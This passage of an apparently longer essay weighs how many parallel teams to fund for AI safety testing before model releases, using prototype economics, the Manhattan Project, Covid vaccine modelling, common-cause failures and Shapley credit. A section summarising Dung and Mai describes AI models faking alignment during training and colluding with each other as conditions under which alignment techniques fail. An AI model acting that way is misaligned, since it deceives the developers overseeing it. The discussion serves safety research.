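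Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out a cheaper plan. The air force could build one prototype and, if it turned out to be poor, abandon it and build another. If the air force builds up to three this way and accepts the third whatever its test shows, the average cost is $80.4 million, less than for any number of prototypes built at once. But the average time rises to 65.7 months. Building three at once is better than this sequence only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000.

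Suppose the air force needs the aircraft within 45 months. Neither Nelson nor Scherer considered a deadline, so the last two columns below are calculated here from Nelson's assumptions.

| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Chance of being ready by month 45 | Chance of being ready by month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months | 40% | 40% |
| Two at once | $88m | 50.8 months | 64% | 64% |
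| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4m | 65.7 months | 40% | 64% |

Building prototypes in sequence saves money because the air force learns from each test whether it needs another one. But it can use that information only if there is time for another attempt. The first test ends in month 20, which leaves 25 months before the deadline, and building and developing a second prototype would take at least 40. The sequence is therefore no more likely to meet the deadline than a single prototype.

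With 60 months, the air force has time to build one prototype and then a second if the first fails. This gives the same 64 per cent chance of success as building two at once, and saves an average of $4 million because the second often isn't needed. Like the air force with 45 months, a safety team with a five-month project and a deadline in month 6 has no time to try again after a failure.

A hard deadline also raises the net cost of extra prototypes. Nobody would finish a poor design that was going to arrive too late, so the second prototype no longer saves any development money. It costs $10 million to build and adds an average of $12 million in development costs, since it is developed only if it turns out to be the good one. This $22 million raises the chance of being on time by 24 percentage points, which is worthwhile if an on-time aircraft is worth more than about $92 million. The third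 prototype is worthwhile above about $119 million.

If there is time for several rounds of trials, it is usually better to spread them out than to run them all in the first. Scherer worked out the most profitable plans for research in which each trial has a 1 per cent chance of success. Two rounds were much more profitable than one, but a third or fourth added little. In an earlier calculation, he assumed that each trial has a 5 per cent chance of success and that the researchers want a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within six rounds. The cheapest plan is to run 6 trials in the first round, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 if none has worked. Most trials are planned for the later rounds because an early success would make them unnecessary.

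Running teams one after another makes more sense if researchers can learn from failed trials, but less if teams working at the same time can help each other or if a second success has value of its own. For the safety tests, a shorter first step would help most. If two weeks of work could show whether a method was promising, the funder could abandon a bad one and still have time for another.

The first step may also be cheap enough to duplicate even when the whole project isn't. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. A funder of safety tests could pay three teams to spend a month on rival methods and then continue with the best. At 2 units per team per month, the three pilots would cost 6 units, compared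 with 30 for three complete five-month projects. But the funder would then depend on one team for the remaining four months.

### The changing favourites of the atomic bomb project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known example of parallel research under time pressure. The American government feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so the project had a deadline, but nobody knew when it was. A bomb needed either uranium with a high share of one rare form or plutonium, and nobody had produced a useful quantity of either.

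In the spring of 1942, James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the atomic bomb project, wrote in a memo to his colleague Vannevar Bush that five production methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could easily separate them by six months or a year. If the project discarded some of them then, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a review in May found no front runner and recommended pushing ahead with three ways of separating uranium and one way of making plutonium.

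The favourites changed repeatedly. In December 1941, according to Scherer, the best methods seemed to be gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, two ways of separating uranium. By the following autumn, electromagnetic separation was the favourite. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says a committee considered putting all its money into this method. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant now called the centrifuge the "weakest horse", and the project cancelled it in November. Atomic Archive reports that the committee also gave gaseous diffusion a lower priority than the electromagnetic plant and the reactor for making plutonium.

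Within a month, the electromagnetic method was in trouble as well. A history from Y-12, the Tennessee site that housed the electromagnetic plant, describes how Conant struggled to keep the method in a report to President Roosevelt. He won only a compromise, a plant to make 100 grams a day instead of a full-scale one. If the project had backed only its favourite method at any point that year, it would soon have had reason to regret the choice.

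By the summer of 1944, the favoured methods and design had run into worse problems. None of the uranium methods was producing pure enough material. The preferred bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another like a gun, turned out not to work with plutonium. The project therefore had no bomb design that could use its plutonium and not enough uranium for the gun design.

Two neglected alternatives rescued the project. One was implosion, a bomb design that a small group had been working on as a second priority. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, reorganised it within two weeks to concentrate on implosion. The other was thermal diffusion, a method of separating uranium that the project had rejected at the start but the navy had continued to study. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could then enrich that uranium further. Lenfle thinks this combination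 very probably saved the uranium bomb.

Managers running parallel projects can combine approaches, add new ones and move people between them. Lenfle concludes that earlier writers were wrong to treat parallel research as a contest from which managers pick one winner. The formula for n teams leaves out these options because it classes each team as either on time or late. Suppose one safety team has good questions but no software for running them, while another has the software but poor questions. Each would miss the deadline alone, but they might meet it by combining their work.

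Unfinished work is easy to combine only if the pieces are compatible. The uranium methods all produced the same material at different levels of enrichment, so one plant could feed the next. Two teams building tests may choose incompatible software unless someone asks them to agree on a format early.

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence about how many approaches other projects should fund. People study it because it succeeded, and it had almost unlimited money, with a final cost that the Department of Energy puts at over $2 billion. Nobody knows how quickly one method would have worked if it had received all the money and staff from the start. The project is better evidence that even leading experts can't always rank approaches in advance, and that a sound approach can be too slow for a particular deadline. Its engineers couldn't get the centrifuge to work in 1942, but according to Scherer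 it later became the method that poorer countries preferred.

### How many Covid-19 vaccines to fund

Covid-19 vaccines are better evidence about numbers because economists estimated the chances of success before the results were known. Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine programme, planned to support two candidates for each of four technologies. Perna (2021), a general who helped to lead the programme, told the Senate that this reduced the risk of failure from problems with safety, effectiveness, manufacturing or scheduling. The programme eventually supported six candidates. According to GAO (2021), the US government's audit office, five of them had reached the last phase of clinical trials by 30 January 2021, including the two that regulators had authorised.

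Some economists thought six was far too few. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) review the work of a group they belong to in *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics*. The programme spent $18 billion, while the group used its model to recommend spending more than three times as much on 27 candidates. In the model, as of August 2020, even the most promising candidate had less than a 29 per cent chance of success, and some others had less than 10 per cent.

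The model works like the formula for n teams, except that the vaccine candidates differ and some share the same technology. Going from the best five candidates to the best 15 raises the chance of at least one success by 15 percentage points and the expected cost from $53.2 billion to $177 billion. The extra cost is justified if vaccinating people three months sooner is worth at least $825 billion. Athey and colleagues estimate that it is worth about twice that.

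Each extra vaccine candidate is less likely to work and more expensive to support. In the proposed scheme, the government pays 85 per cent of the cost of building factories before the trials are over, and successful firms recover the rest through a bonus on each course of vaccine. The fifth candidate has an 18.4 per cent chance of success, so its firm needs a bonus of $33 to make the investment worthwhile. The fifteenth has half the chance, so its firm needs $66, and every successful firm then receives the higher bonus. A safety funder would have the same problem if it had to offer every team the grant that the most reluctant team required.

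The model also selects candidates by how much each adds to the ones already on the list. For example, it ranks an mRNA vaccine above a second inactivated-virus vaccine because the list already includes one of that type, even though mRNA had never before produced a marketed vaccine. But with four candidates, this method raises the chance of at least one success by only about two percentage points over taking the four with the best individual chances. In this model, the number of candidates matters much more than which ones are chosen.

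The best number of vaccine candidates to fund also varies between countries, even though a vaccine's chance of working is the same everywhere. It is 27 for the United States, 21 for Germany and 12 for Chile, and averages 1.3 for low-income countries. Larger and richer countries stand to gain more from an early success, so it is worthwhile for them to fund candidates that are less likely to work.

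In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) projected that the world would finish vaccinating in June 2022, three months earlier than if nobody had built factories before approval. They valued the difference at $1.6 trillion. With the investment they had recommended, the world would have finished in October 2021 and gained another $1.14 trillion. Much of this benefit comes from building factories during the trials rather than from having more than one vaccine, so these figures don't measure the value of redundancy alone.

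Several vaccines worked, and Ahuja and colleagues acknowledged that spreading investment across different candidates had "so far not been critical". They suggested that the world may have been lucky or that they may have underestimated the chances of success. If the chances were much better than they had assumed in their model, 27 candidates would have been more insurance than the United States needed.

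The additional vaccines were still useful because doses were scarce and each vaccine came with its own factories. But once a company has one good set of tests for a model release, a second set mainly adds confirmation. The vaccine estimates therefore support funding more than one team when the stakes are high, but they would exaggerate how many teams should build the same tests.

### Copying a method, trying another or waiting in reserve

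*Simultaneous Redundant Research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, considers deliberate duplication in AI safety research for a scenario where researchers are plentiful and time is short. Teams would first divide a problem into parts. If there were more teams than parts, some would publish their methods before starting, and each spare team would choose one of those methods and carry it out independently at the same time.

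The post claims several benefits for this arrangement. If one team is delayed, another may still produce the result on time. If both finish and their results agree, the second confirms the first much sooner than a later replication would. If their results disagree, the teams can immediately look for what they did differently. The spare teams also gain experience, and naming them in reports of the result gives them more reason to do the work.

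When a result has a deadline, early confirmation may be the most important benefit of running several teams. A company that sees one reassuring test score doesn't know whether the team made a mistake, and repeating the test next year will be too late for the decision. But both teams have to finish early enough to investigate any disagreement. If they report opposite answers just before the decision, the company may believe the one it prefers.

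The proposal depends on having spare researchers, and Kidd thought AI safety was mainly short of research leads. Copying may work fairly well despite that shortage, because newcomers can follow a published method instead of inventing one. It works less well if each copy needs an experienced leader who could otherwise have started something new.

One commenter would probably have a spare team repeat an experiment on the leading hypothesis rather than test an unlikely one. Suppose the leading hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and one experiment has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer about it. A second experiment would cut that chance to 5 per cent, preventing an error five times in a hundred. The unlikely hypothesis would be true only once in a hundred. If preventing an error and finding a true hypothesis are equally important, a new idea becomes the better choice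 once it has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being true, or once further tests of the leading hypothesis would prevent very few errors.

A funder who wants insurance for the tests can therefore ask a second team to copy the first team's method, try a different method, or wait in reserve. The table assumes that the first team has a 0.7 probability of finishing on time, and it leaves out the two other groups. A full five-month project again costs 10.

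| What the second team does | Value it adds | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the method | Up to 21 | 10 |
| Tries a less familiar method, with an on-time probability of 0.4 | 12 | 10 |
| Starts after one month if the first team is in trouble | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Having a second team copy the first team's method is best if the funder trusts the method and is mainly worried about illness, staff leaving or chance errors. Copying adds less protection if the method itself may fail, since both teams would fail together. Giving the second team a different method protects better against that risk, even if that method is less likely to work. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), by Abernathy and Rosenbloom, also recommends trying different approaches because managers learn more about which is best and keep their options open.

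The reserve team costs little because it is usually idle. The example assumes that half of the first team's delays are obvious by the end of month 1, so the reserve starts only 15 per cent of the time. It then has five months for a five-month plan. Only three of the ten earlier projects finished without an overrun, so the reserve has about a 30 per cent chance of being on time. If the release were in month 8, that chance would be 70 per cent, and the reserve would be worth about as much after costs as a team that copied the method from the start. A reserve is useful only if problems show early enough to leave time to act, which is also why Nelson's fighter needed 60 months for a second attempt.

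Preparation can make a reserve team more useful. Lenfle reports that Oppenheimer didn't yet completely trust the measurements that had ruled out the plutonium gun when he began to wind down work on it in July 1944. He asked the project to keep the essential people and equipment for the next month, so that it could return to the gun without losing more than a month. A safety funder could similarly pay a reserve team to arrange access to the model and read the first team's plans, so that it could take over faster if needed.

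Two teams can also aim for different dates. Suppose the release is again equally likely in month 3, 6, 12 or 24. One team produces the reduced version of the tests by month 2 while another produces the full version by month 5. Their combined impact is 39.4, compared with 27.7 for the full version alone, so the reduced version adds about 12 units for two months' work.

### Using AI agents as extra teams

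AI agents may make extra teams much cheaper. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that runs several teams of agents on the same task and can stop when the first one finishes. With five teams, it was about twice as fast as a single team and completed about as many tasks, at 2.2 to 2.6 times the cost. But five teams were only slightly faster than three. The formula has the same diminishing returns, though the tasks here were much shorter than a research project.

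*AgentRxiv* (2025) tested parallel work on something closer to research, with automated laboratories writing papers as they looked for more accurate methods. Three laboratories working in parallel reached each level of accuracy sooner than one working alone. The three produced 120 papers and reached 79.8 per cent, while the single laboratory produced 40 and reached 78.2 per cent. The parallel laboratories ran some similar experiments because none could see what the others had found until they finished. Without a deadline, a gain of 1.6 percentage points would hardly justify three times as many papers, but the earlier result could make the extra work worthwhile if the decision came before the single laboratory was done.

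A funder with a fixed number of agents has to choose between more teams and larger ones. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares many agents working alone, one large team, and several teams of moderate size. The moderate teams did best, and their lead over separate agents grew with the budget. Agents working alone had many chances to succeed but did poorly on average, while one large team had only one chance. The experiments were small, with 10 or 11 team runs per task, and used only one setup for the agents.

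The comparison also relied on a way to identify the best result, which a funder may not have for the safety tests. Ten teams of agents could produce ten sets of tests by month 2, but someone would still have to work out before the company's last meeting which set measures the danger properly.

### Whether a second team should carry on

Most researchers encounter redundancy when they find that another team has already started their project. Suppose the other team has a 70 per cent chance of finishing its tests on time, the researchers have a 50 per cent chance, and having tests by the deadline is worth 100 units. There is a 30 per cent chance that the company will have no tests without the researchers, and they can supply them half the time, so continuing adds 15 units on average. They should switch only if their time would be worth more than 15 units elsewhere.

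*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows that uncertainty can justify some duplication, but competition can still produce too much. If four teams were already working, each with a 0.5 probability of finishing on time, a fifth would add only about 3 units. Its researchers would do more good on almost any other project they thought worthwhile, even one with no deadline.

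## Shared failures, coordination and credit among parallel teams

The formula for several teams assumes that their delays are independent. But two teams testing the same model may both be waiting for the same company to give them access. A *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several teams or methods fail together, limits how much protection a funder can get by adding teams.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that something delays every team past the deadline. If this doesn't happen, each team has a 62.5 per cent chance of being on time, independent of the others. A single team's on-time probability is then 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5, as in the earlier example. With n teams:

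```
chance that at least one of n teams is on time = 0.8 × (1 − 0.375^n)
```

| Number of teams | Chance of tests if delays are independent | Chance of tests with the shared cause | Value the last team adds with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 75% | 68.8% | 18.8 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75.8% | 7 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 78.4% | 2.6 |

The chance of success never passes 80 per cent, however many teams there are. If each team costs 10 units, the funder should now pay for two teams instead of three. The money for the third team might do more good if spent on making the shared failure less likely. With two teams, halving the chance of that failure adds 8.6 units, while a third team adds only 7.

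A second team is worth less here because it is more likely to be late if the first team is. If the first team is late, there is a 40 per cent chance that the shared cause is responsible, so the second team's chance of being on time falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. A team that the shared cause can't affect would be a better choice even if its chance of being on time were only 40 per cent.

Past projects probably won't show how large the shared risk is. In this example, both teams are late 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if their delays were independent. A funder would need records of several hundred pairs of teams to tell these rates apart reliably. It is more practical to ask each team what could stop it and look for answers they share.

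### What the teams have in common

Some shared causes make every team late. The company may give outsiders access to the model only a week before its decision, or a funder may run short of money and stop paying all its teams at once. Other shared causes leave the same gap in every team's work. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications, which focused mostly on how a paper would look, affected which projects people were willing to take on. Three teams inside such a company could all avoid the same awkward question.

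Teams can also finish on time and all be wrong for the same reason. If they all use questions that were in the model's training data, the model may do well on every team's test by remembering the answers. If they all use the same method, they may all miss a dangerous skill that the method doesn't bring out. This can be worse than a delay, because the company will take the teams' agreement as confirmation.

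Suppose a set of tests has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. Two independent sets would both miss it 4 per cent of the time. If half of each set's misses came from a shared blind spot, both would miss it about 11 per cent of the time.

AI assistants could create blind spots like this across the whole field. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. The errors were most alike among the largest and most accurate models, which safety teams are most likely to use. Choosing models from different companies did not remove the problem.

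Ten teams of agents running on one model therefore provide much less insurance than the formula implies. Checking their work with another model has a similar weakness, because that model may miss the same mistakes or favor reasoning that resembles its own. Gradient Institute recommends including human reviewers, fixed rules and AI judges with different training, and treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar question as a possible warning sign.

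### Whether different alignment methods fail together

Alignment researchers have a similar problem with methods. No known method makes AI systems reliably safe, so many researchers favour defence in depth, which means using several protections in case some fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates how much this approach depends on the protections failing independently. If ten protections each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still 10 per cent.

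Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and asked whether each might fail under seven conditions. They did no experiments, but reasoned through each of the 49 combinations using earlier research. The conditions were:

- developers are unwilling or unable to accept the costs of safety, such as worse performance;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals;
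- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

The table counts the conditions under which Dung and Mai think each technique might fail.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions for failure, out of seven |
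|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
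| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the combined work | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training and share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but companies may reject them as too costly. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail if safety training generalizes poorly to new situations, as could every other technique on the list except Scientist AI. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

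Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from most others. The calculation for teams supports this, since a team unaffected by the shared failure with a 0.4 chance of success was better than an exposed team with a 0.5 chance.

Their analysis is only weak evidence about teams, because it covers how a technique might fail to make AI safe, not whether a team will finish by month 6. Teams using very different techniques may all be late if they depend on the same grant, and teams that share a technique may be late for unrelated reasons. Dung and Mai also left out safety testing, which is what the teams in the example are doing.

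Even for techniques, the counts are not probabilities, because one of the seven conditions might be almost certain and another very unlikely. Some judgements are also unsettled. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They call the work exploratory and their list of conditions incomplete.

### Why too many teams join

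Extra teams add less value when their failures share causes, but they may still have their own reasons to join. Such private incentives can lead competing firms to duplicate too much research, as the economist Pankaj Tandon showed in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*. Each firm cares about its own chance of winning, and part of that chance comes at its rivals' expense.

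In a simple version, independent teams each cost 10 units and have a 0.5 probability of finishing on time. One of the teams that finish on time, chosen by luck, receives a prize of 100. If three teams have entered, a fourth raises the expected value of the result by only 6.3, but its own expected prize is 23.4. It therefore joins, and others follow until there are nine. Together they spend 90 to produce an expected 99.8, a net gain of 9.8. Three teams would have produced a net gain of 57.5.

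Prestige, like the prize, can give teams a reason to stay in a crowded field, since the losing teams in Hill and Stein's races still received nearly half of the citations. A funder who rewards teams for publishing, whether or not anyone needed another result, also gives them a reason to stay.

Crowding also takes people away from other problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) model researchers choosing among many open problems and find that competition puts too many of them on the most rewarding ones. Researchers keep moving to a good problem until it is no better for them than the least valuable problem that anyone is solving. In an extreme case, all the research together is worth no more than if everyone had worked on that least valuable problem. In AI safety, a well-publicised model release could attract five teams while a less famous company's model attracts none.

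Coordination can reduce this waste, but it can also reduce the variety of approaches. Letina (2016) finds in *The road not taken* that a merger between competing firms reduces both duplicated research and the variety of projects they develop. Similarly, safety teams that agree on everything may avoid duplication by working on different parts of the problem, but all use the same approach and fail together.

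### Coordinating without failing together

The easiest remedy is for each team to share its plan before it starts, including its method, dependencies and expected finish date. This may take a few days, and it shows whether two teams are about to do the same thing. Todd (2017), in *How can we best work together as a community*, argues that people who share goals often overlook coordination, and that coordination makes specialising and passing on knowledge more valuable. The danger of sharing plans is that teams may also adopt each other's assumptions.

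Sharing software has a similar trade-off. Two independent teams, each with a 50 per cent chance of having tests in time, might agree to run their tests with the same program. If the program works, it saves enough time to raise each team's chance to 65 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that stops both. The chance that at least one team has tests in time rises from 75 to 79 per cent. With three teams, the same agreement lowers it from 87.5 to 86.1 per cent, because the group already had a better chance of success, so it gains less from the saved time and loses more if the program fails.

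A funder can also start several teams and stop the weaker ones at a checkpoint. For example, three independent teams might each cost 2 units a month for five months. At the end of month 2, each team is equally likely to be doing well or badly. A team doing well has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and one doing badly has a 20 per cent chance. The funder keeps a team only if it would add more value than the 6 units its last three months cost.

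If two or three teams are doing well, the funder should keep two of them, and if only one is doing well, it should keep that one. But if all three are doing badly, the funder should keep them all, because each still adds more than 6 units. A rule that stopped every struggling team would leave nobody working on the tests one time in eight.

Without the checkpoint, the three teams cost 30 units and have an 87.5 per cent chance of producing tests. With it, they cost 22.5 units on average and have an 84.1 per cent chance, so the net gain rises from 57.5 to 61.6 units. This advantage disappears if preparing for the review takes long enough to lower each team's chance by 5 percentage points, so a short call about what already works is better than a formal report.

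A team that stops should hand over its questions, data and notes on what failed, in a format the others can read, and the teams can agree to this at the start. The remaining team has to spend time understanding this material, so a finished set of questions is more useful than half-written software. The remaining team also inherits any mistakes in the material, so it should check a sample before relying on it.

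Giving teams different methods protects their independence best, but at least one team may have to use a less familiar method, and the results will be harder to compare. Teams can make comparison easier by agreeing on what decision the tests should inform and how to report the scores. They can then keep their results to themselves until both have finished, but warn each other immediately about any problem that affects everyone, such as late access.

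All of this depends on teams being honest about their progress. A team that expects no credit if it stops at month 2 has a reason to hide its problems.

### Dividing the credit

If two teams both deliver good tests on time, and having tests is worth 100, each team's counterfactual impact is 0 because the company would still have had the other team's tests. Their joint impact is 100 because the company would have had no tests if neither team had delivered.

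*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. It recommends dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a method from the mathematics of cooperation that averages what each participant adds on joining, over every order in which they could have joined. If either of two teams could produce the same result alone, and that result is worth 100, whichever team comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 50.

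The method is attractive because its shares always add up to the total, participants who contribute equally get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. It also assigns blame in some cases where counterfactual impact assigns none. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, when a single release would have done all the damage. No one person's release changed the outcome, because the other nine would have done the same damage, but the method gives each person a tenth of the blame.

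Adding up counterfactual impacts can also give too much credit. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. Each can fund a separate project worth 10 units, or they can combine their money for one project worth 15. Each could claim all 15 units for the joint project, because it needed both donations. If each chose the option with the larger counterfactual impact, they would produce 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value gives each of them 7.5 for the joint project, so they would choose the separate projects.

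However, the shares depend on whom we count as a participant. If we count one of the two test-building teams as two organisations, both of them necessary, the shares become 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7. That team's combined credit falls from 50 to 33.3, although its work is unchanged. Sempere found a similar effect in an invented vaccination campaign. A charity's cost for each vaccination credited to it rose from $0.40 to $2.20 when he counted the government as ten organisations instead of one.

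*Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) outlines an argument that no way of attributing value can have every property we might want. Teams should therefore agree on how to share credit before they start, when none of them knows which rule would favour them.

### Deciding whether to start

A fair way to divide credit may still be a poor way to choose projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* describes three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. If the other two are certain to try, a team has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. The post argues that funders who credit each team with only that 12.5 per cent chance could reject all three, even when a vaccine would be well worth the cost. It calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation.

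One commenter replied that 12.5 per cent is the right figure if the other two teams really will go ahead. All three teams go wrong if they assume this while they are all still deciding. Cotton-Barratt's two donors, each hoping that the other will pay, are in much the same position. The commenter suggested that if the teams share a goal, they can talk and choose how many should try.

The same reasoning applies to the safety tests. The table shows what happens with three possible teams if success is again worth 100 but each team now costs 15.

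| How the teams decide | Teams that start | Chance of success | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assumes that the other two will start | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Each starts if its Shapley share is worth more than its cost | 3 | 87.5% | 42.5 |
| They choose the best number together | 2 | 75% | 45 |

If teams use the Shapley value to decide whether to start, they avoid the worst outcome, but one team too many starts. The total value with three teams is 87.5, so each team's share is 29.2, well above its cost, even though the third team adds only 12.5. Another commenter pointed out that a positive share shows only that joining is better than doing nothing, so each team should also consider its other options.

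Shapley shares also mislead if people calculate them as though a settled decision were still open. If Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back, Alice should complete it, because that adds 15 units and her alternative adds 10. The post's discussion cites Ord's suggestion that people should use Shapley values only when the other decisions are still "live". If everyone else's choice is fixed, Alice is the only participant left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

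The post's author replied that few decisions are completely fixed. A large funder that has announced this year's grants will still respond next year to what others paid for. A team joining others for a single release can usually treat the others' plans as fixed, but two funders who expect to support tests for every release should decide together which teams each will fund.

### Judging the result afterwards

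When two teams both succeed, we can say that neither one changed the outcome only with hindsight. When the second team decided to start, nobody knew that the first would finish on time. If the teams are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time, there are four equally likely outcomes.

| Outcome | Second team's counterfactual impact | Second team's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
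| Both are on time | 0 | 50 |
| Only the first is on time | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second is on time | 100 | 100 |
| Both are late | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 25 | 37.5 |

The funder should use the second team's average impact, 25, when deciding whether to fund it, even though the team makes no difference in three of the four outcomes. To judge the decision fairly, the funder should record each team's estimated chance of success when it makes the grant and compare these estimates with the results of many grants.

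For example, a funder that paid for 20 such second teams should expect about five to have made the difference. The probability that none would, by chance alone, is about 0.3 per cent. If none did, the first teams may have been more reliable than the funder thought, or the two teams in each pair may have tended to fail together.

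## Safety work that must be ready before a model is released

The example so far treats a release as a single event. In practice, a company gives a model to more and more people over weeks or months, and it can undo some of these steps more easily than others.

### What a release decides

A company that runs a model on its own computers can still limit who uses it after release, add filters that block dangerous requests, or withdraw it. The company may therefore still act on test results that arrive late, so the deadline for testing is soft. The deadline is much stricter if the company publishes the model's weights, since it can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards.

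Even a company that can restrict its model can't undo what people have already done with it. If someone uses the model to steal a hospital's records in the first week, blocking such requests in the second week won't get the records back.

Companies can also hold a model back. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of its most capable new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, describes this pause as a hold on some newer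 models until filters against misuse improve.

If a company is willing to wait, unfinished safety work delays the release instead of missing it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company in the example would postpone its month 6 release until somebody's tests were ready. The team's impact then falls from 60.7 to about 30, plus the value of shortening the delay. So the team should ask the company what it will do if no results arrive.

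### From training to release

OpenAI divides a model's development into three stages. During research, it trains and tests the model in isolated computer systems. During internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and during external deployment, outsiders use it too. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for an earlier check, in which a company prepares structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards).

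Each decision needs different safety work, and leaves different options open.

| Decision | Work that can change it | What the company can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue training | Secure isolation, monitoring, faults found in the previous model | Stop the run or retrain the model |
| Let employees use the model | Tests for deception and sabotage, limits on the model's access to other systems | Restrict its use, though the model may already have helped to build its successor |
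| Let selected outsiders use it | Tests of hacking ability, rules for choosing the outsiders | Withdraw their access |
| Release it to the public | Tests for misuse, filters for dangerous requests | Restrict or withdraw it, unless the company has published the weights |

Safety findings also have to reach the company early enough for it to act on them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days may be enough to adjust a filter or postpone a launch, but probably not to retrain a model. If only retraining can correct a fault, the company needs to hear about it during training.

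Somebody must also have the power to act on a worrying test result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside evaluator could not block a deployment under OpenAI's proposal, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Unless American law changes, an outside evaluator with a worrying result mostly has to persuade the company to act.

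### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published information about how much time outside evaluators had to test models before release. The table gives some of the entries. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which studies the safety of AI models.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
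|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various outside testers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
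| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI started recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. The testing times listed for later models appear much shorter, but they don't show a steady decline. Many companies never say how long testing lasted, and the list leaves those models out. An AI model also did most of the research for the list, and miclchen, who spot-checked the results, tells readers to verify them in the original documents.

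Still, a week is short by policymakers' standards. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Among the models released since the code appeared in July 2025, only GPT-5 came close to that. Evaluators may also have less time for testing than the dates suggest, since they have to set up their software and write up the results. The version they test can differ from the one the company releases.

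### Government testing

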